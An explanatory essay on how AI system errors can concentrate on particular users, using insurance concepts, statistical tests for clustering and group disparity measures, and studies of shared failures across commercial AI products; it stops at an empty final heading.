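# When AI Failures Fall on Particular Users: Measuring the Concentration and Deciding Who Should Bear the Cost

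## Even and uneven failures, and the insurance terms for discussing them

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people in areas such as lending, hiring and medical triage, and every such system gets some cases wrong. A failure, or error, is an output or decision of a system in use that is wrong for the person it concerns and can leave that person worse off. A developer builds the model, and a deployer puts it to use on or for people. Both usually describe the system's quality by its average failure rate, which is the share of cases in which it fails. Readers can use that rate to estimate how many errors to expect, but not who will be affected. Two systems with the same rate can leave their users in very different positions, because one may fail anyone while the other repeatedly fails the same few people. Error concentration is the degree to which a system's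 errors fall on few users, beyond what chance would produce.

### One service, three patterns

Suppose an AI service has 100,000 users who each make 10 requests a year. It gets 2,000 of the million requests wrong. Each error costs the user 500 dollars, so users lose a total of 1 million dollars a year. At least three patterns of risk fit those totals.

In pattern A, every request has a 0.2% chance of error, whoever makes it. In pattern B, 5,000 users share a known trait and face a 4% chance of error on each request, while the other 95,000 face none. Pattern C has the same split, but nobody can yet tell who the 5,000 are.

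The totals are equal because a million requests at a 0.2% error rate and 50,000 requests at a 4% error rate both produce 2,000 errors. But the two cases differ in a single user's expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If each error costs 500 dollars, a user who makes ten requests a year has an expected annual loss of 10 dollars at the 0.2% rate and 200 dollars at the 4% rate.

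| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | all 100,000 | 5,000 with a known trait | 5,000 whom nobody can yet pick out |
| Chance of error per request, for those at risk | 0.2% | 4% | 4% |
| Average error rate over all requests | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total yearly loss | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Yearly expected loss of a user at risk | 10 dollars | 200 dollars | 200 dollars |

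Collecting 10 dollars in advance from each of the 100,000 users would raise 1 million dollars, enough to cover every loss in all three patterns. In pattern B, charging each of the 5,000 users 200 dollars and everyone else nothing would raise the same amount. The arithmetic also holds in pattern C, but the scheme is unusable there because nobody knows which users to charge.

The differences can be much larger than in this example. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI for driverless trains, describes a hypothetical detector that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks in at most one case in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, which is 200 times as often. If the two groups are equally large, the average is roughly one in 100 million, and the detector passes. The paper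 proposes applying the limit to each skin-colour group separately. That is sensible, but it works only if the tester already knows which groups to check, and in pattern C there is no list of groups.

Averages also depend on whom the tester samples. In a simpler example from the same paper, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In pattern B, a tester who recruits nobody with the trait will measure an error rate of zero, even though the service costs 5,000 people a million dollars a year.

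Pattern C describes what people know, and that can change. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) note in *Measuring the right thing* that several years passed before anyone noticed how much less accurate facial recognition systems were on darker-skinned faces. They also cite a health-care algorithm, in use since at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, so the white patients received more help. Researchers published that finding in 2019. For years the people affected were in something like pattern C, although any tester could have recorded the trait that identified them.

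### Unequal risk, repeated harm and harm to a group

A complaint that a system "keeps failing the same people" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Risk is unequal when, before anything has gone wrong, some users are more likely than others to suffer an error. This is true of patterns B and C but not of pattern A. A person at high risk may still never be harmed. If each request fails independently of the others, about 3,320 of the 5,000 users in pattern B get through the year without an error.

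One person can be harmed repeatedly even when all users face the same risk. In pattern A, about 18 of the 100,000 users will suffer two or more errors in a year through bad luck alone. In pattern B, about 290 will. One user with two errors therefore proves little about the system. Errors can also recur because nothing the victim does after the first one makes the next less likely. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) raises this worry about AI systems that adapt to each user. If users have no clear way to report harm and no sign of whether a report changes the system's later behaviour, they may meet harmful output repeatedly before the system adjusts to them.

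Group harm depends on who the victims are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts of discrimination require the groups to be "socially salient", meaning that membership structures how people deal with one another in important social contexts. Race, religion and gender qualify. The trait in pattern B might be one of these, or it might be owning an old model of phone. The expected loss is 200 dollars either way, but discrimination in this sense comes into question only in the first case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the risk of "unequal performance across groups", where accuracy depends on group membership because of design decisions and biased training data. Failures that fall on owners of an old phone fit this category poorly.

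These features can occur in any combination. The train detector has unequal risk and a socially salient group but hardly any repeated harm, because few people are on the tracks more than once. Pattern C might conceal a group harm if the 5,000 turn out to share a dialect that nobody checked for. Pattern A has only repeated harm, which falls on 18 unlucky users.

### How insurance works

Insurers have long dealt with uneven risks, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, argue that insurance closely parallels machine learning. A machine-learning developer uses features of a person, such as age, to predict an outcome. An insurer does the same and expresses the prediction as a price.

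That price is the premium. Members pay premiums into a risk pool, which pays for members' losses. Each member swaps a small chance of a large loss for a small certain payment. The insurer bases the premium on the member's expected loss, plus an amount for administration and other expenses.

The pool can make this promise because of the law of large numbers, by which the average result over many independent cases settles close to the expected one. A single user in pattern A has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing 500 dollars or more. A pool of 100 such users should expect two errors a year, but it will have none in about one year in seven, and four or more equally often. With all 100,000 users in the pool, the number of errors will be between roughly 1,910 and 2,090 in 95 years out of 100, and the cost per member will stay within about 45 cents of 10 dollars. Fröhlich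 and Williamson describe how the same regularity changed attitudes to industrial accidents between about 1870 and 1910. Nobody could predict which worker would be injured, but the totals were regular, and people came to see accidents as something to provide for collectively.

This law requires the losses to be independent. If one faulty update breaks the service for everybody in the same week, the losses arrive together and a bigger pool doesn't make the total more predictable. The risks don't have to be equal, though, so the yearly total in pattern B is just as predictable as in pattern A. Any reason to charge the 5,000 more must therefore be something other than the need for a predictable total.

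Risk classification means sorting the insured by expected loss to decide what to charge them or whether to exclude them. In the United States, the actuarial profession's guidance is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005). The Actuarial Standards Board (2026) reported that a task force was still developing a revision in 2025. Under the standard, actuaries should choose characteristics that correlate with expected cost, but they need not show that a characteristic causes the cost. Others should also be able to verify the characteristic. For example, "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" meets this requirement, but "blindness" does not. Each class should be fairly uniform but large enough to support statistics, and these aims conflict. Rates count as equitable, or "fair", if differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.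 The board applied this narrow sense of the word only to rates. By this standard, an insurer could sort the users in pattern B into two classes at 200 dollars and zero, provided that the trait is verifiable. It could not do the same in pattern C, which has no characteristic to sort by.

Much of the pressure to classify comes from adverse selection. People who know that they are at high risk buy more cover, and people at low risk buy less or leave. *Better Together?* (2021) explains that when everyone pays the same, people at low risk have a reason to form a cheaper pool elsewhere or go without insurance. Suppose that cover in pattern B is voluntary and costs 10 dollars. The 95,000 users who face no errors pay this and receive no payout. If half of them leave, the remaining members must pay 19 dollars each to cover the same million dollars. If nine in ten leave, the price rises to 69 dollars,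 and if they all leave, it reaches 200. The Actuarial Standards Board cites a historical warning, the failure of the nineteenth-century assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that took no account of age.

Adverse selection occurs only when members can leave the pool and have some idea of their own risk. A compulsory pool stops them from leaving. In pattern C, members start out not knowing their risk, but this may change. Only 5,000 of the 100,000 users face any errors, so anyone who knows the pattern and suffers one error can infer that they belong to that group. By the end of the first year, about 1,680 people could have made this inference.

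Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care to prevent a loss. A user who gets 500 dollars back after every error has less reason to check the service's output before acting on it, and a deployer whose insurer pays the claims has less reason to repair the service. Insurers commonly respond by making the insured bear part of each loss. This helps more when the insured could have prevented the loss, which is doubtful for a user who cannot see the error coming.

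### Three principles for sharing the loss

Under actuarial fairness, each person should contribute an amount equal to their own expected loss. Under chance solidarity, people with the same expected loss share their losses, which evens out only luck. Under risk solidarity, people with different expected losses share their losses, so those at low risk subsidise those at high risk. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give car insurance as the standard example of chance solidarity, and health insurance with one fixed premium regardless of health as an example of risk solidarity.

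In pattern A, every user's expected loss is 10 dollars, so a flat charge of 10 dollars is actuarially fair, and lucky users pay for the losses of unlucky ones.

Pattern B requires a choice between charging by risk and sharing the cost equally, which is an old dispute. Charging each of the 5,000 users 200 dollars is actuarially fair. It still involves chance solidarity, because the two-thirds of them who have no error that year pay for the third who do. Charging everyone 10 dollars is risk solidarity, because the other 95,000 users contribute 950,000 dollars towards losses they will never have, a subsidy of 190 dollars for each of the 5,000.

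Pattern C is harder to classify because expected loss depends on what the person calculating it knows. Given what anyone currently knows, each user has a 5% chance of being among those whose expected loss is 200 dollars, so a flat charge of 10 dollars looks actuarially fair. Measured against the real risks, it involves exactly the same subsidy as in pattern B. The same 10 dollars can change from a fair price into a subsidy once somebody discovers the trait.

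All three principles cover how to divide a loss among the members of a pool, but not whether the members should bear it. That question matters with AI because the errors come from a product that other people built and deployed.

The first question about a system is whether its errors cluster on particular users. If they don't, users have nothing to dispute among themselves. If they do, the next questions are which users they fall on and whether anyone could have known beforehand, since nobody can charge, warn or protect a group they can't identify. The moral question is then whether a million dollars of loss is worse when it falls on 5,000 people than when 100,000 run the same small risk of it. It is possible to decide whether the people at risk, all users, or the developer and deployer should pay only after answering these questions.

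## Counting errors per user and testing whether they cluster

An average error rate is calculated over requests, so it doesn't show whether errors cluster on particular users. To find out, a tester has to count errors by user and work out how uneven the counts would be if everyone ran the same risk. The tester first defines the error and the harm it does, then chooses a unit to count by, links errors to people, and compares the counts with chance. Particular groups are examined last because some group will always look unlucky, even when everyone runs the same risk.

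### Defining the error and its cost

A lender's system can refuse a loan to an applicant who could repay it or approve one who cannot. A bad approval costs the lender money and may leave the borrower in debt. A tester who counts only wrongful refusals will get different totals per person from one who counts both errors, so the tester should decide which errors to count before seeing whom they affected.

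The same kind of error can harm some people more than others. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied photo-search software that reports an object that isn't in the picture. The researchers asked 80 people which everyday objects they associated with men or women, then showed participants search results containing errors. Errors that reinforced a stereotype, such as finding a non-existent oven in a photo of a woman, felt more harmful than neutral ones, and women felt this more than men did. Men minded more when the software wrongly found cosmetics on men than on women. The measurable harm was mostly in how people felt, since the experiments found little immediate change in anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

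When some errors cost more than others, the tester should add up each user's losses as well as counting their errors. In the running example, every error costs 500 dollars, so users rank the same on both totals.

### Choosing the unit and linking errors to people

An error in a single request can harm a person or a whole household, and each unit needs its own baseline for testing whether errors cluster. Suppose the 100,000 users live in 50,000 two-person households. Under even risk, about 37 households would suffer two or more errors in a year, compared with 18 individual users. If the trait in pattern B runs in households, as a dialect might, the number rises to about 474 households, compared with 291 individual users under that pattern. The choice of unit also matters for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. When one early mistake spoils the steps after it, a tester who counts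 errors by step will record a cluster even though the user suffered only one failure.

Linking errors to users requires an identifier that lasts through the year. Accounts are an imperfect substitute for people. Someone with two accounts looks like two users with one error each, and a family sharing an account looks like one user with many errors.

Checking outputs is expensive, but 10,000 checks can reveal repeated errors if the tester picks 1,000 users at random and checks all ten requests from each. That sample would contain about three users with repeated errors in pattern B, against an expected 0.2 in pattern A. Checking a random 1% of all requests also takes 10,000 checks. It would find about 20 errors, enough to estimate the average error rate roughly, but in pattern B it would catch two errors affecting the same user only about once in 28 years.

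### Comparing the counts with chance

If a user makes *m* requests and each fails independently with probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* errors:

$$P(k)=\binom{m}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{m-k}$$

In pattern A, *m* is 10 and *p* is 0.002 for everyone. In patterns B and C, *p* is 0.04 for 5,000 users and zero for the rest. The expected numbers of users are:

| Errors in the year | Pattern A | Patterns B and C |
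|---|---|---|
| None | 98,018 | 98,324 |
| One | 1,964 | 1,385 |
| Two | 18 | 260 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 31 |

Almost all users have no errors in either column, so the evidence is in the bottom two rows. If risk were even, the number of users with two or more errors would fall between 10 and 26 in about 95 years out of 100, so a tester who finds 291 can rule that out.

The baseline has to account for how much each person uses the service. Suppose every request is equally likely to produce an error, but 5,000 heavy users make 100 requests each, half of the total. They will suffer about half of the errors, and roughly 90 users will have two or more. That exceeds the baseline of 18 because of uneven use, not clustering. A simple remedy is to shuffle the 2,000 errors at random over the million requests several thousand times, keeping each user's number of requests fixed, and count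 the users with two or more errors each time. Heavy users still lose more in total, which may matter when deciding who should pay.

Statisticians have compared accident counts with what chance would produce for more than a century. *Covariate Models for Accident Data* (MacKenzie, 1985) traces the practice to an 1898 analysis of deaths from horse kicks in ten Prussian army corps. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined repeated accidents, including those among women making high-explosive shells during five weeks of the First World War. The natural baseline was the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, but it did not fit the factory's counts, as Treibergs (2011) explains in *Munitions Example*. MacKenzie describes two rival explanations for this kind of misfit. Either some people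 ran a higher risk all along ("unequal liability"), or one accident changes the chance of the next ("contagion").

Language models can also produce a misfit because they may get the same question wrong every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) counts wrong answers that one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, repeated identically in all ten samples. Suppose each user in pattern A asked one question ten times, and the model got each question either always right or always wrong. About 200 users would get ten errors each and everyone else none. The counts would look extremely concentrated, although every user had the same 0.2% chance of asking a question the model gets wrong. Counting distinct questions instead of requests would remove most of this effect.

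A second year of data makes it much easier to tell whether errors cluster. In pattern A, the 1,982 users who suffered an error in the first year will suffer about 2% of the second year's errors, which matches their share of the users. In patterns B and C, the 1,676 users who suffered an error in the first year will suffer about a third of the second year's errors. This comparison follows a method by the criminologists John Hipp and Young-An Kim, who rank streets by one year's crime and count the next year's crime on the worst of them. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, point out that the method mixes concentration with persistence. If a large shop moves, thefts may follow it to another street and be just as concentrated there. An update to an AI model could likewise move the errors from one small group to another, and a comparison across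 the update would miss the clustering in each year. Persistence also doesn't prove that some users are inherently more prone to errors, since a wrong entry left in a user's file could cause errors in both years.

### Why the usual concentration figures mislead

The most familiar way to report concentration is the share of all errors borne by the most affected 5% of users:

$$S_{5}=\frac{\text{errors suffered by the most affected 5\% of users}}{\text{all errors}}$$

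In pattern A, 5% of users is 5,000 people, but fewer than 2,000 have any errors, so the 5% with the most errors account for 100% of errors. This also holds in patterns B and C. Criminologists have the same problem when they measure how concentrated crime is on city streets. Chalfin and colleagues note that New York had 295 homicides in 2018 and about 119,000 street segments, so even if no segment had more than one, 0.25% of segments would account for every homicide.

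The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes in the whole distribution. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If *n* users stand in order from least to most affected, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the share of all errors that user *i* suffers, then:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\left(2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,y_i-n-1\right)$$

For pattern A this gives 0.980, and for patterns B and C it gives 0.986. Either number would be extreme for income, yet every user in pattern A faces the same risk. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016) explain why in *More Places than Crimes*, using an example of ten crimes spread over ten places, one in each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. Removing five of the crimes at random raises it to 0.5, because a crime can't be divided between two places and so perfect equality is impossible when there are fewer crimes than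 places.

They propose measuring from the most even distribution that the data allow. With *c* errors and *c* smaller than *n*, the corrected coefficient works out as:

$$G'=1-\frac{n}{c}\,(1-G)$$

The corrected coefficient is about 0.02 for pattern A and 0.28 for patterns B and C, which is a large improvement. It still depends on the error rate, because two errors sometimes fall on the same user by chance, and more often when errors are more common. If the service got 10% of requests wrong, with the risk still even, the corrected coefficient would be about 0.50. In *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, Prieto Curiel (2019) found the same effect in 10,000 simulated populations with equal risk for everybody. As crime became rarer, the ordinary Gini coefficient rose and the corrected one fell. A deployer whose error rate changes from year to year could therefore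 report a change in concentration even though the spread of risk has stayed the same.

Chalfin and colleagues instead find the smallest share of streets that accounts for half the crimes, and subtract it from the share they get after scattering the crimes at random. By this measure, crime in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia was still concentrated, though less than earlier studies had reported. In the running example, about 0.98% of users account for half the errors in pattern A and 0.68% in pattern B. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is free of the bias, but a reader could hardly tell from it that 5% of the users carry all the risk.

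A better approach is to estimate the risks that produced the counts. The "rare event concentration coefficient" assumes that the population is a mixture of people with different rates, estimates those rates, and takes their Gini coefficient. With the true rates, it would be 0 for pattern A and 0.95 for patterns B and C. In Prieto Curiel's simulations it came closest to the ideal, although the estimates were somewhat noisy. *A novel rare event approach* models road accidents similarly, with an accident rate that differs between stretches of road.

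Motor insurers face this problem with claims. *A Claim Score for Dynamic Claim Counts Modeling* (2018) describes the standard method, which starts from a Poisson model with the policyholder's known characteristics and adds a random term for differences that those characteristics don't explain. These differences make the variance of the counts larger than their mean, so dividing the variance by the mean gives a quick check that also works for AI error counts. The ratio is almost exactly 1 in pattern A and 1.34 in patterns B and C.

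### Measuring differences between groups

Everything so far gives identical results for patterns B and C, and more data of the same kind won't separate them, because a list of errors per user doesn't show what the victims have in common. To tell the patterns apart, the tester needs group labels or some other trait that predicts errors. Past errors are one such trait, but two-thirds of the people at risk have none after a year. They make up 3.4% of all users without errors, and the rest face no risk.

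With labels, the simplest measure is the gap between the error rates *e* of two groups:

$$\Delta=|e_g-e_h|$$

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) write in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that prominent fairness metrics require identical error probabilities, a gap of zero, for people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. In pattern B the gap is 4 percentage points. It would be the same whether the group had 50 members or 50,000, so the gap is a poor guide to the total damage. With more than two groups, the tester must also decide which to compare.

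Worst-group error avoids that choice by taking the highest rate:

$$W=\max_g e_g$$

Worst-group error also ignores group size and is very sensitive to chance. Suppose 100 groups of 50 users each all face the even risk of pattern A, and each group makes 500 requests, with one error expected per group. At least one group will still have four or more errors with 85% probability, and its measured error rate will then be at least 0.8%, four times the average. A tester should therefore report worst-group error with an interval around it, or set a minimum group size and accept that smaller groups go unexamined.

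Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed using the generalised entropy index, another measure from the study of income inequality. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the benefit that person *i* receives divided by the average benefit, *n* is the number of people, and α is a constant other than 0 or 1, the index is:

$$E=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i^{\alpha}-1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

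Its attraction is that, unlike the Gini coefficient, it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. If *w<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share of all the people, *r<sub>g</sub>* is its average benefit divided by the overall average, and *E<sub>g</sub>* is the index calculated inside the group, then:

$$E=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,r_g^{\alpha}\,E_g}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sum_g w_g\,r_g^{\alpha}-1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{between groups}}$$

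The between-group part depends on group size. In one of their examples, group A makes up 70% of the people who deserve a negative decision and group B the other 30%. False positive rates of 80% for A and 60% for B give a between-group inequality of 0.06. Swapping the rates gives 0.04, even though the gap is 20 percentage points in both cases.

With α = 2, the index for error counts in the running example is about 25 for pattern A, all of it luck, and 33.5 for pattern B. The difference between people with and without the trait accounts for 9.5 of the 33.5, and the remaining 24 is luck among the 5,000. Luck also affects one of the paper's main results. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, overall unfairness under one model reached almost 0.6, while the part between race and gender groups never exceeded 0.01. Speicher and colleagues take this as a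 warning that methods aimed at group differences may address only a small part of the total. But each defendant appears once, with one outcome, so the within-group part must include a good deal of chance, and the between-group share can be small even when the group difference is serious.

Dividing people into finer groups never lowers the between-group part of the index, and when each person is a separate group, that part equals the whole index. Splits can therefore be compared only if they use the same groups. The index also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. In pattern B, it is 33.5 for errors per user but 0.00013 for correct answers per user, because nearly everyone gets nine or ten right. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one could mislead.

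The measures compare as follows, using expected values and treating users with and without the trait as the two groups.

| Measure | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with two or more errors | 18 | 291 | 291 |
| Share borne by the most affected 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Gini coefficient, corrected for sparse data | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
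| Generalised entropy of errors (α = 2) | 25 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Between-group part | 0 | 9.5 | unknown |
| Gap between group error rates | 0 | 4 points | unknown |
| Worst-group error rate | 0.2% | 4% | unknown |

Few first checks work better than comparing the number of repeat victims with the number expected by chance. The comparison is easy to explain, and it separates the patterns by a factor of 16.

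### Searching for groups nobody has labelled

If the counts show clustering that no known group explains, a tester can look for a new group, for example by training a second model to predict, from everything on record about a user or request, whether the first model will fail. The cases with the highest predicted risk then form a candidate group. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations from Pali by risk without using reference translations. A panel of language models found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest items in the test sample, compared with 1.4% to 4.6% in the other risk bands. A group found this way can still exclude most of the failures. In this study, reviewing the riskiest fifth of the whole collection would catch only an estimated 40% of the major errors.

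Multicalibration is more systematic. A risk prediction is calibrated if, among all cases given a 4% risk, about 4% fail. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a large collection, such as the groups defined by all combinations of recorded traits. An algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. In pattern B, a prediction of 0.2% for every request is calibrated overall, but the true rate is 4% in the group with the trait, so the algorithm would raise the prediction for that group. It can do this only if the recorded data capture the trait or something closely related to it.

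For language models, the way a person writes is a promising trait to record. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) profiles the writing errors of 2,277 people, using 50 past sentences from each, and tests search systems on queries containing each person's typical mistakes. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) adds spelling, phonetic and register errors to translation prompts, in combinations meant to resemble particular kinds of user. Such tests can show that a writing habit predicts failure before the system goes into use, which would turn a pattern C into a pattern B. But because they use constructed queries, they can't replace a count of the failures each customer experiences over a year.

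Searching many groups for high error rates produces false alarms. With ten yes-or-no traits, a tester can form 59,048 groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each one. At the usual 5% significance level, a system with perfectly even risk could produce nearly 3,000 false alarms. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each group to less than one in a million. A group of 50 users with a 4% error rate would still pass easily, with about 20 errors where even risk would produce one. But a group of five users with two errors, where even risk would produce 0.1, would not pass. Testers can instead search half the data and test only the best candidate on the other half, which avoids such a strict threshold but leaves fewer errors for each stage.

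### Missing reports, missing users and missing data

Many deployers learn of errors only when users complain, which distorts per-user counts more than averages. If users report one error in ten, the expected number of reported errors in pattern B falls from 2,000 to 200, but the expected number of users with two reported errors falls from 291 to about 4, because both errors have to be reported.

Unequal reporting can also create or hide a group difference. Suppose that people with the trait are twice as likely as others to report an error, but risk is even, as in pattern A. They are 5% of users but will file 9.5% of the reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) gives a lower bound on a group's risk. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average,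 then its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. A group that is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 and overreports by at most 25% therefore has at least 1.4 times the average risk. The weak point of this method is *b*, which cannot be estimated from the reports alone.

They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. By testing 29 age and sex groups on the reports in order of arrival, they could have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. The Bonferroni correction required few extra reports, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the method requires someone to pool the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have no deliberate step for this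 and seem to achieve little beyond the individual cases.

Users who leave also drop out of the counts. If every user in pattern B quit after a first error, no user would have two, so the main sign of clustering would disappear. The next year's average error rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.135%, because a third of the people at risk had gone. A deployer could easily mistake that for a better product. The remedy is to set the list of users at the start of the year and count leavers' errors up to the day they left.

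Small samples distort the indices. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) shows that the Gini coefficient of a small sample of Poisson counts is biased, and that subtracting an estimate of the bias reduces it. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) analyses how far generalised entropy in a sample can differ from its true value. Clustering is harder to measure in better models because they make fewer errors. In one of the comparisons in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, GPT-6 Astra made only six errors, too few for any statistic to show much about how they cluster.

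Often the labels are missing too. The vaccine database did not record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't test for differences along those lines. The vaccination figures gave age and sex only separately, so the researchers estimated the size of each combined group by multiplying the two shares. A deployer may also have good privacy reasons for not holding such data. Errors per user can be counted with a random code in place of each name, but testing a group requires knowing the trait, and a file that links traits to a year of requests is sensitive even without names. Publishing results only for groups above a minimum size protects individuals but hides the small groups whose high error rates barely move the average.

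## Checking whether other systems fail the same people

Someone who gets a wrong answer from one service can often try another, as a patient sees a second doctor or a loan applicant goes to a second bank. Error counts for a single system don't measure whether the alternatives work. The 5,000 users at risk in pattern B are much better off if a rival service works for them than if it fails them too. A systemic failure occurs when every available system fails the same person.

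Suppose a second service has the same 100,000 users and the same totals: 2,000 errors in a million requests, all among 5,000 users. If the two groups of 5,000 are unrelated, about 250 people will be at risk from both services, and both will get the same request wrong about four times a year. If both services put the same 5,000 people at risk but otherwise err independently, they will share about 80 errors a year. If they get exactly the same requests wrong, they will share all 2,000, and switching will help nobody. A tester who knows the first service's 2,000 errors can tell these cases apart by sending those requests to the second.

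Services are more likely to fail the same people when their developers use the same components. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers deploy the same system, or systems that share components such as training data. The paper warns that this could lead to "outcome homogenisation", in which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with.

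### The failure matrix

The basic tool is a table that *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) calls the failure matrix. Each row stands for a person or a request and each column for a system. An entry is 1 if the system fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a column is that system's error rate, and a row of ones is a systemic failure. In the paper's example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, so each company has a 20% error rate whichever candidates it rejects. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least two offers.

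Inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by coincidence. The 2022 measure by Bommasani and colleagues therefore divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. With *k* systems whose error rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>k</sub>*, it is:

$$H=\frac{\text{share of cases that all } k \text{ systems fail}}{e_1\times e_2\times\dots\times e_k}$$

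A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. For the two services, the expected number would then be 0.2% of 0.2% of a million requests, which is four.

| The second service's errors | Requests both get wrong | *H* | First service's errors that the second corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on an unrelated 5,000 users | 4 | 1 | 99.8% |
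| Fall on the same 5,000 users, independently | 80 | 20 | 96% |
| Fall on the same requests | 2,000 | 500 | 0% |

Switching systems can help even when the ratio is high. In the middle row, the ratio is 20, but a user who switches after an error would still get a correct answer 96% of the time. The ratio's maximum also depends on accuracy. It can reach 500 for two services that each fail 0.2% of requests, but only 5 for two that each fail 20%. A tester should report the ratio together with the share of one system's failures that the others repeat, since that share is what matters to someone deciding whether to switch.

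A group version uses each group's error rates instead of individual outcomes. When people are grouped by the trait from pattern B, it gives 20 in both the middle and bottom rows. A tester who has only group rates therefore can't distinguish a group that can get help elsewhere from one that can't.

Bommasani and colleagues used these measures to test whether shared components cause shared failure. On three datasets common in fairness research, training on the same data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Outcomes were more homogeneous when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they adjusted the model itself.

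### Nine commercial systems, 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues looked for systemic failures in commercial products, using an existing audit of nine systems from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Three recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The auditors had run them on eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022.

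One dataset, DIGIT, has about 2,000 recordings and ten possible answers. Microsoft's system got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the systems failed independently, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings:

$$0.217\times0.259\times0.472\approx0.027$$

In fact, all three failed on 12.9%, so *H* is about 4.9. Both of the other systems also failed in 59% of the cases Microsoft's got wrong, compared with the 12% expected if their errors were independent. Trying all three products would have been far less useful than you would expect from their separate error rates.

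Joint failures were more common than independence predicts in all eleven datasets. In FLUENT, another set of spoken commands, the error rates were only 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1%. Chance alone would produce about one joint failure in 30,000 recordings, but there were about 300. That makes *H* roughly 260, even though only 1% of recordings were affected. Each row in these matrices is a recording, image or text, and one person with an unusual voice could account for many rows, so the figures don't show how many people every product failed.

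Improvements in accuracy did little to help people whom all three systems failed. The researchers looked at which earlier mistakes a system corrected whenever its accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, only 10% of the corrections were on cases that both other systems had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the possible corrections. When Amazon's text system improved on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, it corrected its mistakes on 78 texts that both rivals had got wrong. But it also began to fail on 78 others that both rivals were failing, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Some of this is to be expected, because a case that all three systems get wrong is probably hard for systems of that kind, while a case that only one gets wrong may be a near miss that a small update fixes.

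The researchers also studied 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. They compared two AI models with two board-certified dermatologists. For the darkest skin tones, the rate at which both models were wrong was 8.2 percentage points above what independence predicts. For the lightest, it was 1.5 points below. The dermatologists' results did not differ significantly by skin tone. Overall, though, the two doctors failed together more than the two models did, relative to chance, so a second human opinion is not fully independent either.

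The companies had not disclosed their training data, so nobody could check whether shared data caused the shared failures. Each provider sees only its own system's results, and Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, points out in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people.

### Language models and job applications

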